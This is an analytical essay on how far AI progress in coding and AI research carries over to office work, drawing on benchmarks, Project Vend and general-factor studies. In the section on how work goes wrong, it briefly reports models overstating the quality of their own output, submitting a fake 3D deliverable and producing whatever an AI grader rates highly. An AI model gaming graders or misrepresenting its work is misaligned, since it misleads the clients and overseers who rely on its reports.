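Results on the first OSWorld suggest that full completion will rise as well. Clark notes that the best models' scores rose from about 30% in July 2025 to about 75% a year later. Progress has also been quick on AutomationBench, a separate test of business workflows. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported scores of 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, released only two months earlier.

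The models did worst on tasks where they had to track many items, reconcile conflicting information, find out something the screen didn't show, or adapt when the requirements changed. Toner's colleague faces much the same difficulties with the university portals.

### A model runs a shop

A task that lasts an hour or two ends before most of its consequences appear. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the butter-delivery robot, ran a longer experiment called Project Vend. They put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers over the office's messaging system. People at Andon Labs did the physical work, such as refilling the fridge.

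Claudius was quite good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes because staff thought they would be funny, then sold them for less than it had paid. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After someone pointed this out, it said it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

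Strangest of all, it once told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

In a second phase, Anthropic moved the shop to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and improved their tools. The model could now see what it had paid for each item and keep proper records of customers and orders. It also had to look up actual prices and delivery dates before quoting them. The shop then mostly made a profit. The newer models explain some of the improvement, but much of it came from the record-keeping and required checks, which human businesses also use to guard against staff forgetting things.

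It still made mistakes that an experienced manager would probably have avoided. It was ready to agree to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, it offered that person a security guard job below California's minimum wage.

Claudius had unusually difficult customers, because people at an AI company enjoy trying to fool an AI shopkeeper. A human new to the job might have lost some money too. But Claudius gave discounts to everyone, agreed to stop and then started again a few days later, and a human shop assistant who did that would soon lose the job.

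Models have improved a lot since then. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes telling Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for people who sell equipment to local governments. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to find planned park and water projects, then produced the first issues, a marketing plan and a price. This is far beyond anything Claudius did. But Claudius had trouble running a business, and launching one tests planning and research more than the patience to run it.

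### How the work goes wrong

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the failures on the Remote Labor Index by what was wrong with the product. Of the work that AI systems submitted, 45.6% was of poor quality, 35.7% was incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted files and 14.8% was inconsistent, with some projects in more than one category. These categories don't identify what caused the failures, since an incomplete video could come from forgetting the brief or from never watching the result. Sorting failures by their likely cause is less exact, but it lets us ask whether the same weakness would also hurt an AI that does AI research.

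Some models drew floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, and others couldn't hear a piece of music well enough to write it down. These weaknesses in perception would matter little in AI research, because code, experiment logs and papers are mostly text and numbers. An AI could therefore be excellent at research and still fail a large share of the freelance projects. The claim that an AI able to help build AI could also do office work is weakest for tasks that depend on perception.

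Some models have had trouble with memory over long work. Claudius went back to giving discounts, and the models on OSWorld 2.0 lost track when there were many items to follow. AI research also depends on memory, since a researcher who forgot which experiment used which settings would draw the wrong conclusions from the results. Written records help in both office work and research, and programmers have more of them because their tools automatically save every change to the code.

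In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending-machine business, models in 2025 often ran the business well for a while and then broke down. Some assumed that an order had arrived before it had, and never recovered. One tried to report a routine daily fee of $2 to the FBI as a crime. The breakdowns didn't tend to happen when the model's working memory was full, so a lack of memory was probably not the main cause, and adding more won't necessarily prevent them.

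A model can follow every instruction and still get an office task wrong because it doesn't know an unwritten fact, such as which supplier always delivers late. Research teams rely on unwritten knowledge too. A new member might spend a week on an idea that a colleague already tried and abandoned. This is a minor problem for a coding tool, since the researcher using it knows the history, but an AI that replaced the whole team would have nobody to ask.

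Anyone who opened the file would catch an empty file or an eight-second video. The Center for AI Safety found that models overestimated the quality of their own work, and that adding a second agent as a critic improved the work. But AI critics are also unreliable. When the researchers replaced the human evaluators with an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. The judge had matched people's overall pass rate on the older models that the researchers used to adjust it, but it became too lenient when the work got better. It would have had to open and inspect the 3D file to catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom.

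This weakness would hurt an AI researcher more than any other. A client will complain about an empty file the same day, but a false research result can mislead other researchers for months. Coding models have some protection because programs can test their code, but no test can show whether an experiment answered the right question.

**Models can misjudge what the client wants.** Claudius didn't notice that the soft-drink customer was offering it an $85 profit. Newer models are much more capable but may still have this fault. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression soon after the release, though he says most of the feedback he saw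 was also negative. A researcher with this fault would improve a test score but lose sight of the test's purpose.

Apart from perception, the weaknesses that spoil office work would also spoil research by an AI that worked without people. A model that keeps losing track of orders in a shop probably can't be trusted with a research programme either, and whatever fixes one fault is likely to help with the other. This supports the claim about a system that replaces researchers, but not the claim about a coding tool, which can be very useful despite all of these faults because its user makes up for them.

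### What an ordinary office job adds

All of the tests except Project Vend leave out large parts of the job. On GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the AI gets complete instructions, works alone and hands in its work once. It can't ask the client which of two versions they prefer, and the client can't change their mind halfway through. The Remote Labor Index also excludes jobs that involve dealing with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs done in a team, such as managing a project. Even a score of 100% wouldn't show whether the AI could do those jobs.

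Messy files are another omission. Brand and Burnham describe a third test, APEX-Agents, that gives models tasks in banking, law and consulting on a computer full of duplicates, unfinished work and documents about other clients. The best score was 30% in February 2026. By September, Mercor, the company that runs the test, listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% in *APEX Benchmarks*, but it had revised the tasks, which may account for some of the increase. Even so, clutter alone no longer seems to be a great obstacle. But the clutter in the test is fixed, whereas a real office produces more every day.

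The tests also cover ordinary office jobs poorly. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 tests with the US government's list of occupations. Only 21 of the 51 occupations in office and administrative work have even modest coverage, compared with 29 of the 36 in computing and mathematics. Test designers have concentrated on highly paid work, where AI would be worth the most, so we know more about how well AI can draft a legal opinion than how well it can run a school's front desk.

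A better test would give the AI someone's actual job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes a modest version, in which workers give AI agents tasks they regularly do themselves, judge the results, and repeat this as the models improve. The workers know exactly what a good result looks like and what the organisation needs it for, which an outside evaluator can't learn in 20 minutes.

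Epoch tested six of the newest models on real tasks from its own work in November, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines the results of many tests. Epoch is a research institute, so its standard is probably well above what an ordinary adult could meet in an unfamiliar job. But a new employee there would get some weeks to settle in and colleagues to ask, which no published test has yet given a model.

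## Whether getting better at code makes a model better at other things

Between 2025 and 2026, models became much better at programming, and also at spreadsheets, freelance projects and operating a computer. One possible explanation is transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another. If learning to program also taught a model to do office work, an AI that could help build AI would gain many ordinary abilities too. But developers give each new model more training of nearly every kind, so its abilities could improve together even if none of them improved the others.

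Anyone can compare the published scores of finished models to see which abilities rise together. To find out whether improving one ability improves another, researchers have to train models that differ only in, say, the amount of code in their training data, which takes a lot of computing power.

### Reducing many scores to one

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor influenced all the scores. Researchers now look for such a factor in language models. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, or standard test, and usually apply a calculation called principal component analysis.

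1. Rescale each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. A score *x* becomes *z* = (*x* − average) / spread, so hard and easy tests count equally.
2. Combine the columns into one number for each model, *G* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ. The squares of the weights must add up to 1. Choose the weights that make the models differ from one another on *G* as much as possible.
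3. Work out what share of all the variation in the table *G* accounts for. If the share is large, knowing a model's *G* is nearly enough to reconstruct its whole row.
4. Repeat the process on whatever variation is left, to see whether a second number adds anything.

If all the weights are positive and the share is large, people call *G* a general factor. When every pair of the *K* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the share is

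(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

Twelve unrelated tests would give about 8%, and twelve tests with correlations of 0.8 would give about 82%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this to the data behind Epoch's capabilities index. The first component accounted for about half the variation, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant. It was high for models that were good at operating computers and doing simulated office jobs, and low for models that were good at vision and very hard maths. This second component is the "Claudiness" of the title, and the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

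*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that the first component accounted for a larger share of the variation in newer data, 79.4%. It analyzed 96 entries from a July 2026 leaderboard that had scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks. (The same model could appear several times with different amounts of reasoning.) Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, the test of professional tasks, were used to represent paid work. The data didn't meet the criteria Zhu had set in advance for a separate paid-work factor. The four correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

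Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted them slightly better than one, but with another family of prediction methods, one factor did better than three. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, but probably not all of them.

### What the general factor might be

Release dates account for part of this factor, so it isn't purely a measure of intelligence. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks, and warned that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. METR's measurements, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the later model would beat the earlier one on almost any test.

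Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the effect of time for 19 models and five benchmarks by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over the years and keeping only how far each model scored above or below that line. The general factor's share dropped from 90% to 77%, so most of it remained. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor, but pointed out that removing the effect of release date also removes real progress, since later models have better data and methods.

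Kearns (2026) studied openly available models, whose sizes are public, and argued in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in their scores is largely a stand-in for size. According to Zhu's summary, removing the expected effect of size cut the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

None of this shows why the scores rise together. The general factor certainly exists as a statistical regularity, but Krakauer distinguishes it from a single capacity that causes it, which may not exist. Models learn from much the same internet text, and their developers all work to improve on the same well-known benchmarks. Either fact could produce the correlation without any such capacity.

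Epoch AI calls the two possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves results everywhere. In the contingent world, each ability needs its own work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. The table of scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. Epoch's author took the second component as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced maths without further effort.

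If getting better at code itself makes a model better at other things, the claim that an AI able to help build AI would have ordinary abilities is close to true, at least for abilities that tests of this kind cover. But if these abilities have improved together only because companies train for all of them, a company that cared only about AI research could train a model that could do little else. Companies haven't done so, which may be more because their customers want other abilities than because of the nature of intelligence.

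In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) say that researchers should stop looking for intelligence in benchmark scores. They found that users didn't reliably prefer models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test intelligence. They argue that an engineer can build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo without believing in a hidden quantity called athletic intelligence. They propose measuring how well a model does across a wide range of tasks and how its success falls as the tasks get harder.

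This is sensible advice for someone choosing a model, who can test it on the tasks in question. It's less helpful for predicting how a model will do on a task that nobody has trained it for. A robot with general athletic talent should pick up tennis quickly, while one that learned three sports separately might not, even if both have the same record so far. The two sides disagree about whether a model's skills come from general ability or from separate training on each one.

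The tables also cover a narrow range of abilities. Zhu excluded the only benchmark with pictures because too few models had scores on it, and none of the twelve benchmarks involves a robot or a car. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar factor, accounting for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and treats it partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. A general factor in tests of reading and typing is very weak evidence about physical skills such as cooking.

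The general factor can't show how far one ability lags behind another, even if the table includes every task. The first step in calculating it is to subtract each test's average score, so a test on which models far outperform people looks the same as one on which they do very badly, provided the models rank in the same order on both.

### How long a task can a model do?

METR's time horizon makes levels easier to compare. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, records how long they take, and then sees how often the model succeeds on tasks of each length. If *h* is the model's horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the fitted chance of success is

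*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* log₂(*h*/*t*))).

A model succeeds on 50% of tasks that are as long as its horizon. *β* controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and it averaged about 0.6 on METR's software tasks. With that value, a model succeeds on about 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 23% of tasks four times as long.

The name misleads many people. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours, and the model usually finishes them much faster. The even chance of success applies to those tasks overall, not to each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

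The original tasks were nearly all in software and research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other fields using scores others had published.

| Kind of task | Horizon at 50% | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, maths contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
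| Tesla's driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

METR found no field in which progress had levelled off. But AI ability differed enormously between fields, and it was improving far more slowly in driving than in the rest.

The numbers are rough. For many benchmarks METR had only an overall score, so it assumed that success rates fell as tasks got longer, as they do in software. It also had to estimate many of the human times. For a maths contest, one researcher based them on the exam's time limit and his own experience of taking it. The method failed for questions about videos, because models did nearly as well on long videos as on short ones. Tesla's software also understates how well machines could drive, since Waymo's cars were already carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel.

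Poor tools may partly explain why models did poorly at computer use. The OSWorld paper, which introduced the main test, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models were also far behind on WebArena, where they could read a web page as text instead of looking at a picture of it.

Choosing only from existing benchmarks probably made the fields look more alike than they are. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in America, hardly appear. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated through 2026, METR therefore expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It also warns that even the software tasks are "cleaner"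 than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) suggests that the time a physical task takes a person may be the wrong measure of how hard it is for a robot. Picking up a spoon takes a person about a second but is still hard for a robot.

### A perfect correlation and a two-year gap

Two abilities share a trend if they improve together from model to model. There is a gap in level between them if, at one date, a system is much better at one than the other, measured against people. A shared trend and a gap in level are independent, although people often take a shared trend as evidence that the gap must be small.

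Suppose models can do coding tasks that take a person 100 minutes but only computer-use tasks that take a person 2 minutes, and that both task lengths double every four months. Computer use then lags coding by a factor of 50.

| Months from the start | Code | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 400 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 16 | 27 hours | 32 minutes |
| 24 | 107 hours | 128 minutes |

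One column is always a fiftieth of the other, so the correlation is perfect. But computer use has to double log₂(50) = 5.6 times to reach the level at which code started, and at four months each that takes about 23 months. In general, if the doubling time is *d* and the gap is a factor of *R*, the lag is

*d* × log₂(*R*).

With a doubling time of seven months, the same factor of 50 would mean a lag of more than three years.

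The calculation also assumes that both abilities grow at the same rate. If software doubles every four months and driving every 20, then in 20 months software improves 32-fold and driving twofold. Because both rise steadily, they still look highly correlated, even though the ratio between them has grown 16-fold.

The example is close to METR's finding that computer use was about two years behind. By mid-2026 the gap seems to have been about the same size. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on the 1.6-hour tasks of OSWorld 2.0, which gives a horizon of roughly 20 minutes under METR's formula with the usual *β*, up from about two minutes in early 2025. Over the same period METR's software measurements climbed to around 16 hours, which is 48 times as long and the limit beyond which METR considers them unreliable. The two versions of OSWorld differ and the formula may not suit the newer one, so the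 real factor could easily be 20 or 100. Computer use improved about tenfold in little more than a year, but nothing here suggests that it has caught up.

### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that AI would become good at programming at broadly the same time as it became good at other things. He was disagreeing with Yudkowsky, who had suggested that people are bad programmers for their level of intelligence because evolution gave them no special machinery for programming. On that view, an AI might become vastly better at programming, and so at improving itself, long before it could do much else. Christiano replied that the AI systems that wrote code learned to do so in much the same way and with much the same tools as people. He thought software looked like one more field in which AI was gradually approaching the human level.

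He was right about the trend. Other abilities improved along with programming, and the general factor is what one would expect if he was right. Language models have become useful to accountants and designers in the same few years as they have become useful to AI researchers.

Christiano's view about the level holds up fairly well for desk work and much less well for physical work, though this depends on how much time "broadly the same" allows. A two-year lag in operating a computer is short compared with the decades people used to expect between AI milestones, but it is long compared with the time between model releases now, and AI research could change a great deal in two years. In cooking and driving, general models lag by more than two years' progress, at least in the sense that nobody can yet say when they will catch up.

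He also predicted when things would happen, but not why. Models could reach human level at programming and office work together because getting better at one improves the other, or because companies paid to develop both abilities.

### What happens when you add code

Some published results that look like evidence of transfer are not. Das, Bhattacharya and Gupta (2025) report in *Cross-Task Benchmarking and Evaluation of General-Purpose and Code-Specific Large Language Models* that CodeLlama-34B, which Meta specialised for code, beat general models by 4.8 to 11.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, common sense and maths. They suggest that learning the strict structure of code improved the model's reasoning.

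CodeLlama-34B supposedly beat the general models Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but its size could explain the win without any help from code. It has 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while the general models have about 8 billion and 7 billion. Larger models usually do better, and Das and colleagues found that CodeLlama-34B did better on these tests than the smaller code models.

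CodeLlama-34B may not have outperformed Llama-3-8B. The comparison lists the size of each difference without a plus or minus sign, so it doesn't show which model scored higher. Meta reported a score of about 67% for Llama-3-8B on MMLU, the knowledge test, so a lead of 11.7 points would put CodeLlama-34B at about 78%. The largest model in the Llama 2 family, from which Meta built CodeLlama, scored only about 69% with twice as many parameters. The differences more likely favor Llama-3-8B, which would also fit the paper's remark that code models generally fail at mathematical reasoning.

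A proper test keeps the model's size the same and changes only the training data. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, trained small models at the AI company Cohere, with between 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Compared with training on text alone, adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%. These are relative gains, so 8.2% would turn a score of 50 into about 54. Performance on code became twelve times better, so adding code helped with other things far less than it helped with programming. Too much code did harm, because it replaced text from which the models would have learned about the world.

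Reinforcement learning comes later in a model's training and may transfer differently. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked at more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had improved at maths had not improved in other areas. The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same maths problems in different ways. Copies that learned by reinforcement carried much of their improvement over to other tasks, while those that learned by imitating written solutions often got worse at them.

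Whether getting better at code helps with another task also depends on what that task is. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on tasks with verifiable answers from six areas. The models got better at maths, code and science even when they were trained on a different area, but they needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of maths, code and science in the models' original training text, which reinforcement learning could draw on.

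If this explanation is right, training on code would bring out abilities for which the model already has the material, such as planning a project or checking a document. It would do much less for cooking and driving, because text hardly contains the movements they require, such as turning a fish. However, these experiments all used models much smaller than the ones AI companies now use in their research, and larger models may apply more of what they learn from code to other tasks.

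### Why checkable tasks pull ahead

Partial transfer is enough to make a model jagged. Suppose each month of practice on code raises a model's coding by one unit and its office work by a fraction *f* of a unit. After *n* months, the gap between them has grown by

*n*(1 − *f*).

If *f* is 0.2, ten months of practice add ten units to coding and two to office work. The two scores would be perfectly correlated, so anyone who plotted them might conclude that getting better at coding also improves office work. That would be correct, but office work would improve only a fifth as fast as coding.

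Reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks, so most of the training goes to them, and other abilities depend on what carries over. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model's abilities more uneven by pushing it towards particular goals, and that more varied text at the start of training might reduce this unevenness. They haven't tested either idea.

Reading a clock complicates the explanation. A program can draw a clock face showing ten past four, ask a model for the time and mark the answer, so the task is fully verifiable. But when ClockBench, a test with 180 clock designs, came out in September 2025, the best model got about 13% of the questions right, while people get about 90%. By early 2026 the best scores had risen to about 50%, according to VentureBeat's account of Stanford's AI Index. Better models have come out since, so we shouldn't assume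 that GPT-6 Astra can't tell the time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) sensibly recommends repeating every test of this kind on each new model.

Models were probably bad at reading clocks because few developers had a reason to train them to do it, and because the task needs precise vision. When researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks, the models improved on familiar designs but not on ones with thinner hands or distorted dials. By contrast, a child who has learned to read one clock can usually read others with a different design.

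An ability is easy to improve when its results can be checked, but somebody still has to want the improvement. Once there is commercial demand, a gap can close quickly. Success on WebArena, where models carry out tasks on realistic websites, rose from 15% in 2023 to 74.3% in early 2026. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in practice environments for particular industries. This suggests that a model's ability in other fields depends more on what developers choose to train it for than on its skill at code, since nobody would pay for an accountancy environment if training on code produced accountants. Even so, skills learned in these environments could transfer well to other work once a model has practised in enough of them.

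### Is the unevenness growing?

To calculate their jaggedness index, Morris and colleagues work out *z*, the number of standard deviations the model is above or below the human average, for each task. They limit *z* to between −3 and 3 so that one score far above the human average can't dominate the index. The index, *J*, is the standard deviation of *z* across all the tasks, so a model with the same *z* on every task has a *J* of 0.

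| | Maths contest (*z*) | Visual puzzles (*z*) | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The index fell by more than a third from one model to the next because the newer one improved much more on the puzzles. Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and two tasks are too few for it to be more than that. The human maths scores come from people who enter contests, while the human puzzle scores come from ordinary people. The tests also have a maximum score, so a model with full marks on both would have an index of about 0.47, however badly it read clocks or ran a shop. An index like this tends to fall as models reach the maximum scores, whether or not their abilities are becoming more even.

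In Krakauer's figures, by contrast, the general factor is weaker among newer models. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, it accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks. Among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length, it accounted for 64%. Krakauer takes this as a possible sign of specialisation, but the later group had only four models. Zhu's much larger table from 2026 still has a dominant factor, though it uses different benchmarks and a wider mix of models.

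Even a strong general factor wouldn't rule out jaggedness, because the factor reflects how models differ from one another, not how they differ from people. If every company's models were excellent at code and very bad at reading clocks, one factor could still account for all the differences between them.

Whether the gap between two abilities grows also depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch's capabilities index with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 needn't be the same size as the step from 115 to 130. In the example of code and computer use, the gap grows from 98 minutes to more than 100 hours within two years, but it stays at 50 as a ratio and at 23 months as a delay. All three descriptions are correct. The delay is the most useful for judging how much warning people would get, because it is the time between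 AI being able to do a given amount of programming and being able to do the same amount of ordinary computer work.

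## AI research: what the work requires and what AI now does of it

AI research might require ordinary abilities in the way that being a doctor requires reading. Medical schools don't teach students to read, but every doctor can, because nobody could do the job otherwise. If AI research does require ordinary abilities, an AI that took over the research would have them, even if practice at coding had taught it only to code.

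### Does a researcher's job need nearly everything?

In the Epoch AI essay on broad automation, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research of any kind needs a very broad set of abilities. They disagree with the expectation that AI will automate science first and everything else afterwards. That expectation comes from picturing a scientist as someone who mostly forms hypotheses, analyses data and writes code, as many people do, and models are good at these things. Their argument against it has three premises.

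1. Most of a researcher's tasks need more than abstract reasoning. Researchers also operate software and equipment, interpret images, work with other people and keep long projects on course.
2. An AI that takes over the whole job must do all of this well.
3. Most other jobs need the same abilities, usually at a lower level.

If all three are right, an AI that could replace researchers could already replace most other workers.

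To support the first premise, they went through 14 tasks that the US government lists for medical scientists. They judged that six, such as writing articles and applying for grants, need only abstract reasoning, but that only one of these is among the five most important tasks. The most important task is following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. They then asked GPT-4.5, a language model, to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they need only reasoning, complex use of a computer or physical presence. They concluded that much of research involves handling physical things and working independently for long periods.

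These labels are rough, and Erdil and Barnett call their own guesses. They count teaching laboratory procedures as pure reasoning but planning a study as something more, and one could easily argue the reverse. GPT-4.5's opinion about what a job involves is also weaker evidence than watching people do it.

The bigger problem is that medical scientists, the example chosen, do a lot of their work in a laboratory, while AI researchers do almost all of theirs on a computer.

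### What AI researchers do

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*. Their descriptions of their work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating with others and studying other people's work.

The US government's list of occupations is too vague to add much. The first task it gives for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an engineer does. Denain, Kwon and Ho therefore made their own list in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Its six categories follow the research cycle at a leading AI company and contain over sixty tasks. They split a task if they thought AI would automate two parts of it at very different times.

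One of their categories is running things. Someone has to watch a training run, notice when it starts to go wrong and fix it. Others keep large groups of computers working or make sure the finished model stays available to its users.

Hardly any AI research work needs hands or sharp vision. When a chip breaks, a data-centre technician usually replaces it, not a researcher. Researchers do much of their work by typing commands, so a model can often avoid the mouse clicks it has handled badly in other tasks.

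For AI research, then, the first premise covers only a few abilities: planning over a long period, working with other people and deciding what is worth doing. Denain and colleagues contrast adjusting one small model with coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. Current tests cover the first kind of work much better than the second.

Even some of the teamwork may be necessary only because the researchers are human. Epoch AI notes that AI systems might not need to write memos about their findings if they could share them another way. Future AI might also make progress by methods that don't resemble today's research, in which case a list of what people do would be a poor guide to the abilities AI needs.

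The remaining part of Erdil and Barnett's argument still matters for office work. An AI that could keep five research projects going for months, remember the purpose of each and notice when one had become pointless could presumably learn to run a school's front desk. But nothing on Epoch's list requires learning to turn a fish in a pan or merge onto a motorway.

### Companies choose what to automate first

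*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a forum post replying to Erdil and Barnett, disputes few of their points but gives several reasons why companies might automate AI research early.

AI researchers earn very high salaries, so a company with a limited number of expensive AI workers would save the most money by using them in research. Few regulations require a human to do the work. Mistakes also matter less in research, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to get nearly every operation right. AI companies understand AI research better than any other job, and they have private records of it, such as the history of changes to their own code.

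Salaries and regulations affect where a company uses its AI, but they don't determine what the AI can do. An AI that could do an accountant's job would still have that ability if every copy were being used for research. The records can affect ability, because companies can train on them. A model that has practised on a vast amount of research and very little accountancy may be unable to do the accounts.

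Some people accept Erdil's view that AI research is no easier in itself than other remote work, but still expect AI to take it over first, simply because companies are aiming at it and have the data. *Why is AI progress so much more apparent in coding than everywhere else?* argues that the AI industry is too small to have many priorities and had concentrated on automating engineering. In 2025, people whose working day resembled an AI researcher's therefore noticed much more progress than people in most other jobs.

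So two jobs can need similar abilities and still get very different amounts of training. The reply is a good objection to Erdil and Barnett's prediction about the order in which jobs will be automated. It is a weaker objection to the idea that research requires ordinary abilities, because planning and memory are useful in an office even if a model learned them in a research lab.

### Cotra's lower bar

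In 2022 Ajeya Cotra lowered her estimate of how much an AI would have to do to transform the world. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She came to think it might be enough to automate most tasks in machine-learning research and engineering, since faster AI research could then produce the more capable systems.

She expected this to be easier, partly because automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. She also thought a model could learn much of the work from short tasks, without practising on projects that last for months. There is also a great deal of code to learn from, both in public and inside companies. Most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that led to it.

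Cotra also decided that the first such systems wouldn't need to learn new skills efficiently. She expected coding models that had learned slowly, from huge amounts of data, to speed up AI research enormously before efficient learning arrived. This matters a lot for the claim that an AI able to help build AI would have ordinary abilities, because general competence includes learning quickly, and the AI she described could transform AI research without being able to do that.

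One reader objected that she was treating human labour as the main limit on AI research. Some of the recent advances she cited had combined fairly simple methods with immense computing power. The reader pointed out that removing all the people from such a project wouldn't make the computers any faster.

Cotra's argument is compatible with Erdil and Barnett's because hers is about most of the tasks and theirs is about the whole job. A lot therefore depends on what the remaining tasks are and how much research can speed up while people still do them.

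### What the companies report

Anthropic has published more about this than its rivals. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic released its Claude Code programming tool in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

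In September 2026 Anthropic added a broader measure that covers research as well as code. The measure uses the scale that Denain and colleagues proposed for rating how far AI has automated each task.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up or polishing a text |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
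| 3 | Does large parts of the task under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude had reached level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", on 26% of the company's AI R&D work by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, meaning Claude did large parts of it. None of the work Anthropic measured was at level 5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as finding a problem, working out what to do about it, testing a solution and putting it into use without anyone's help.

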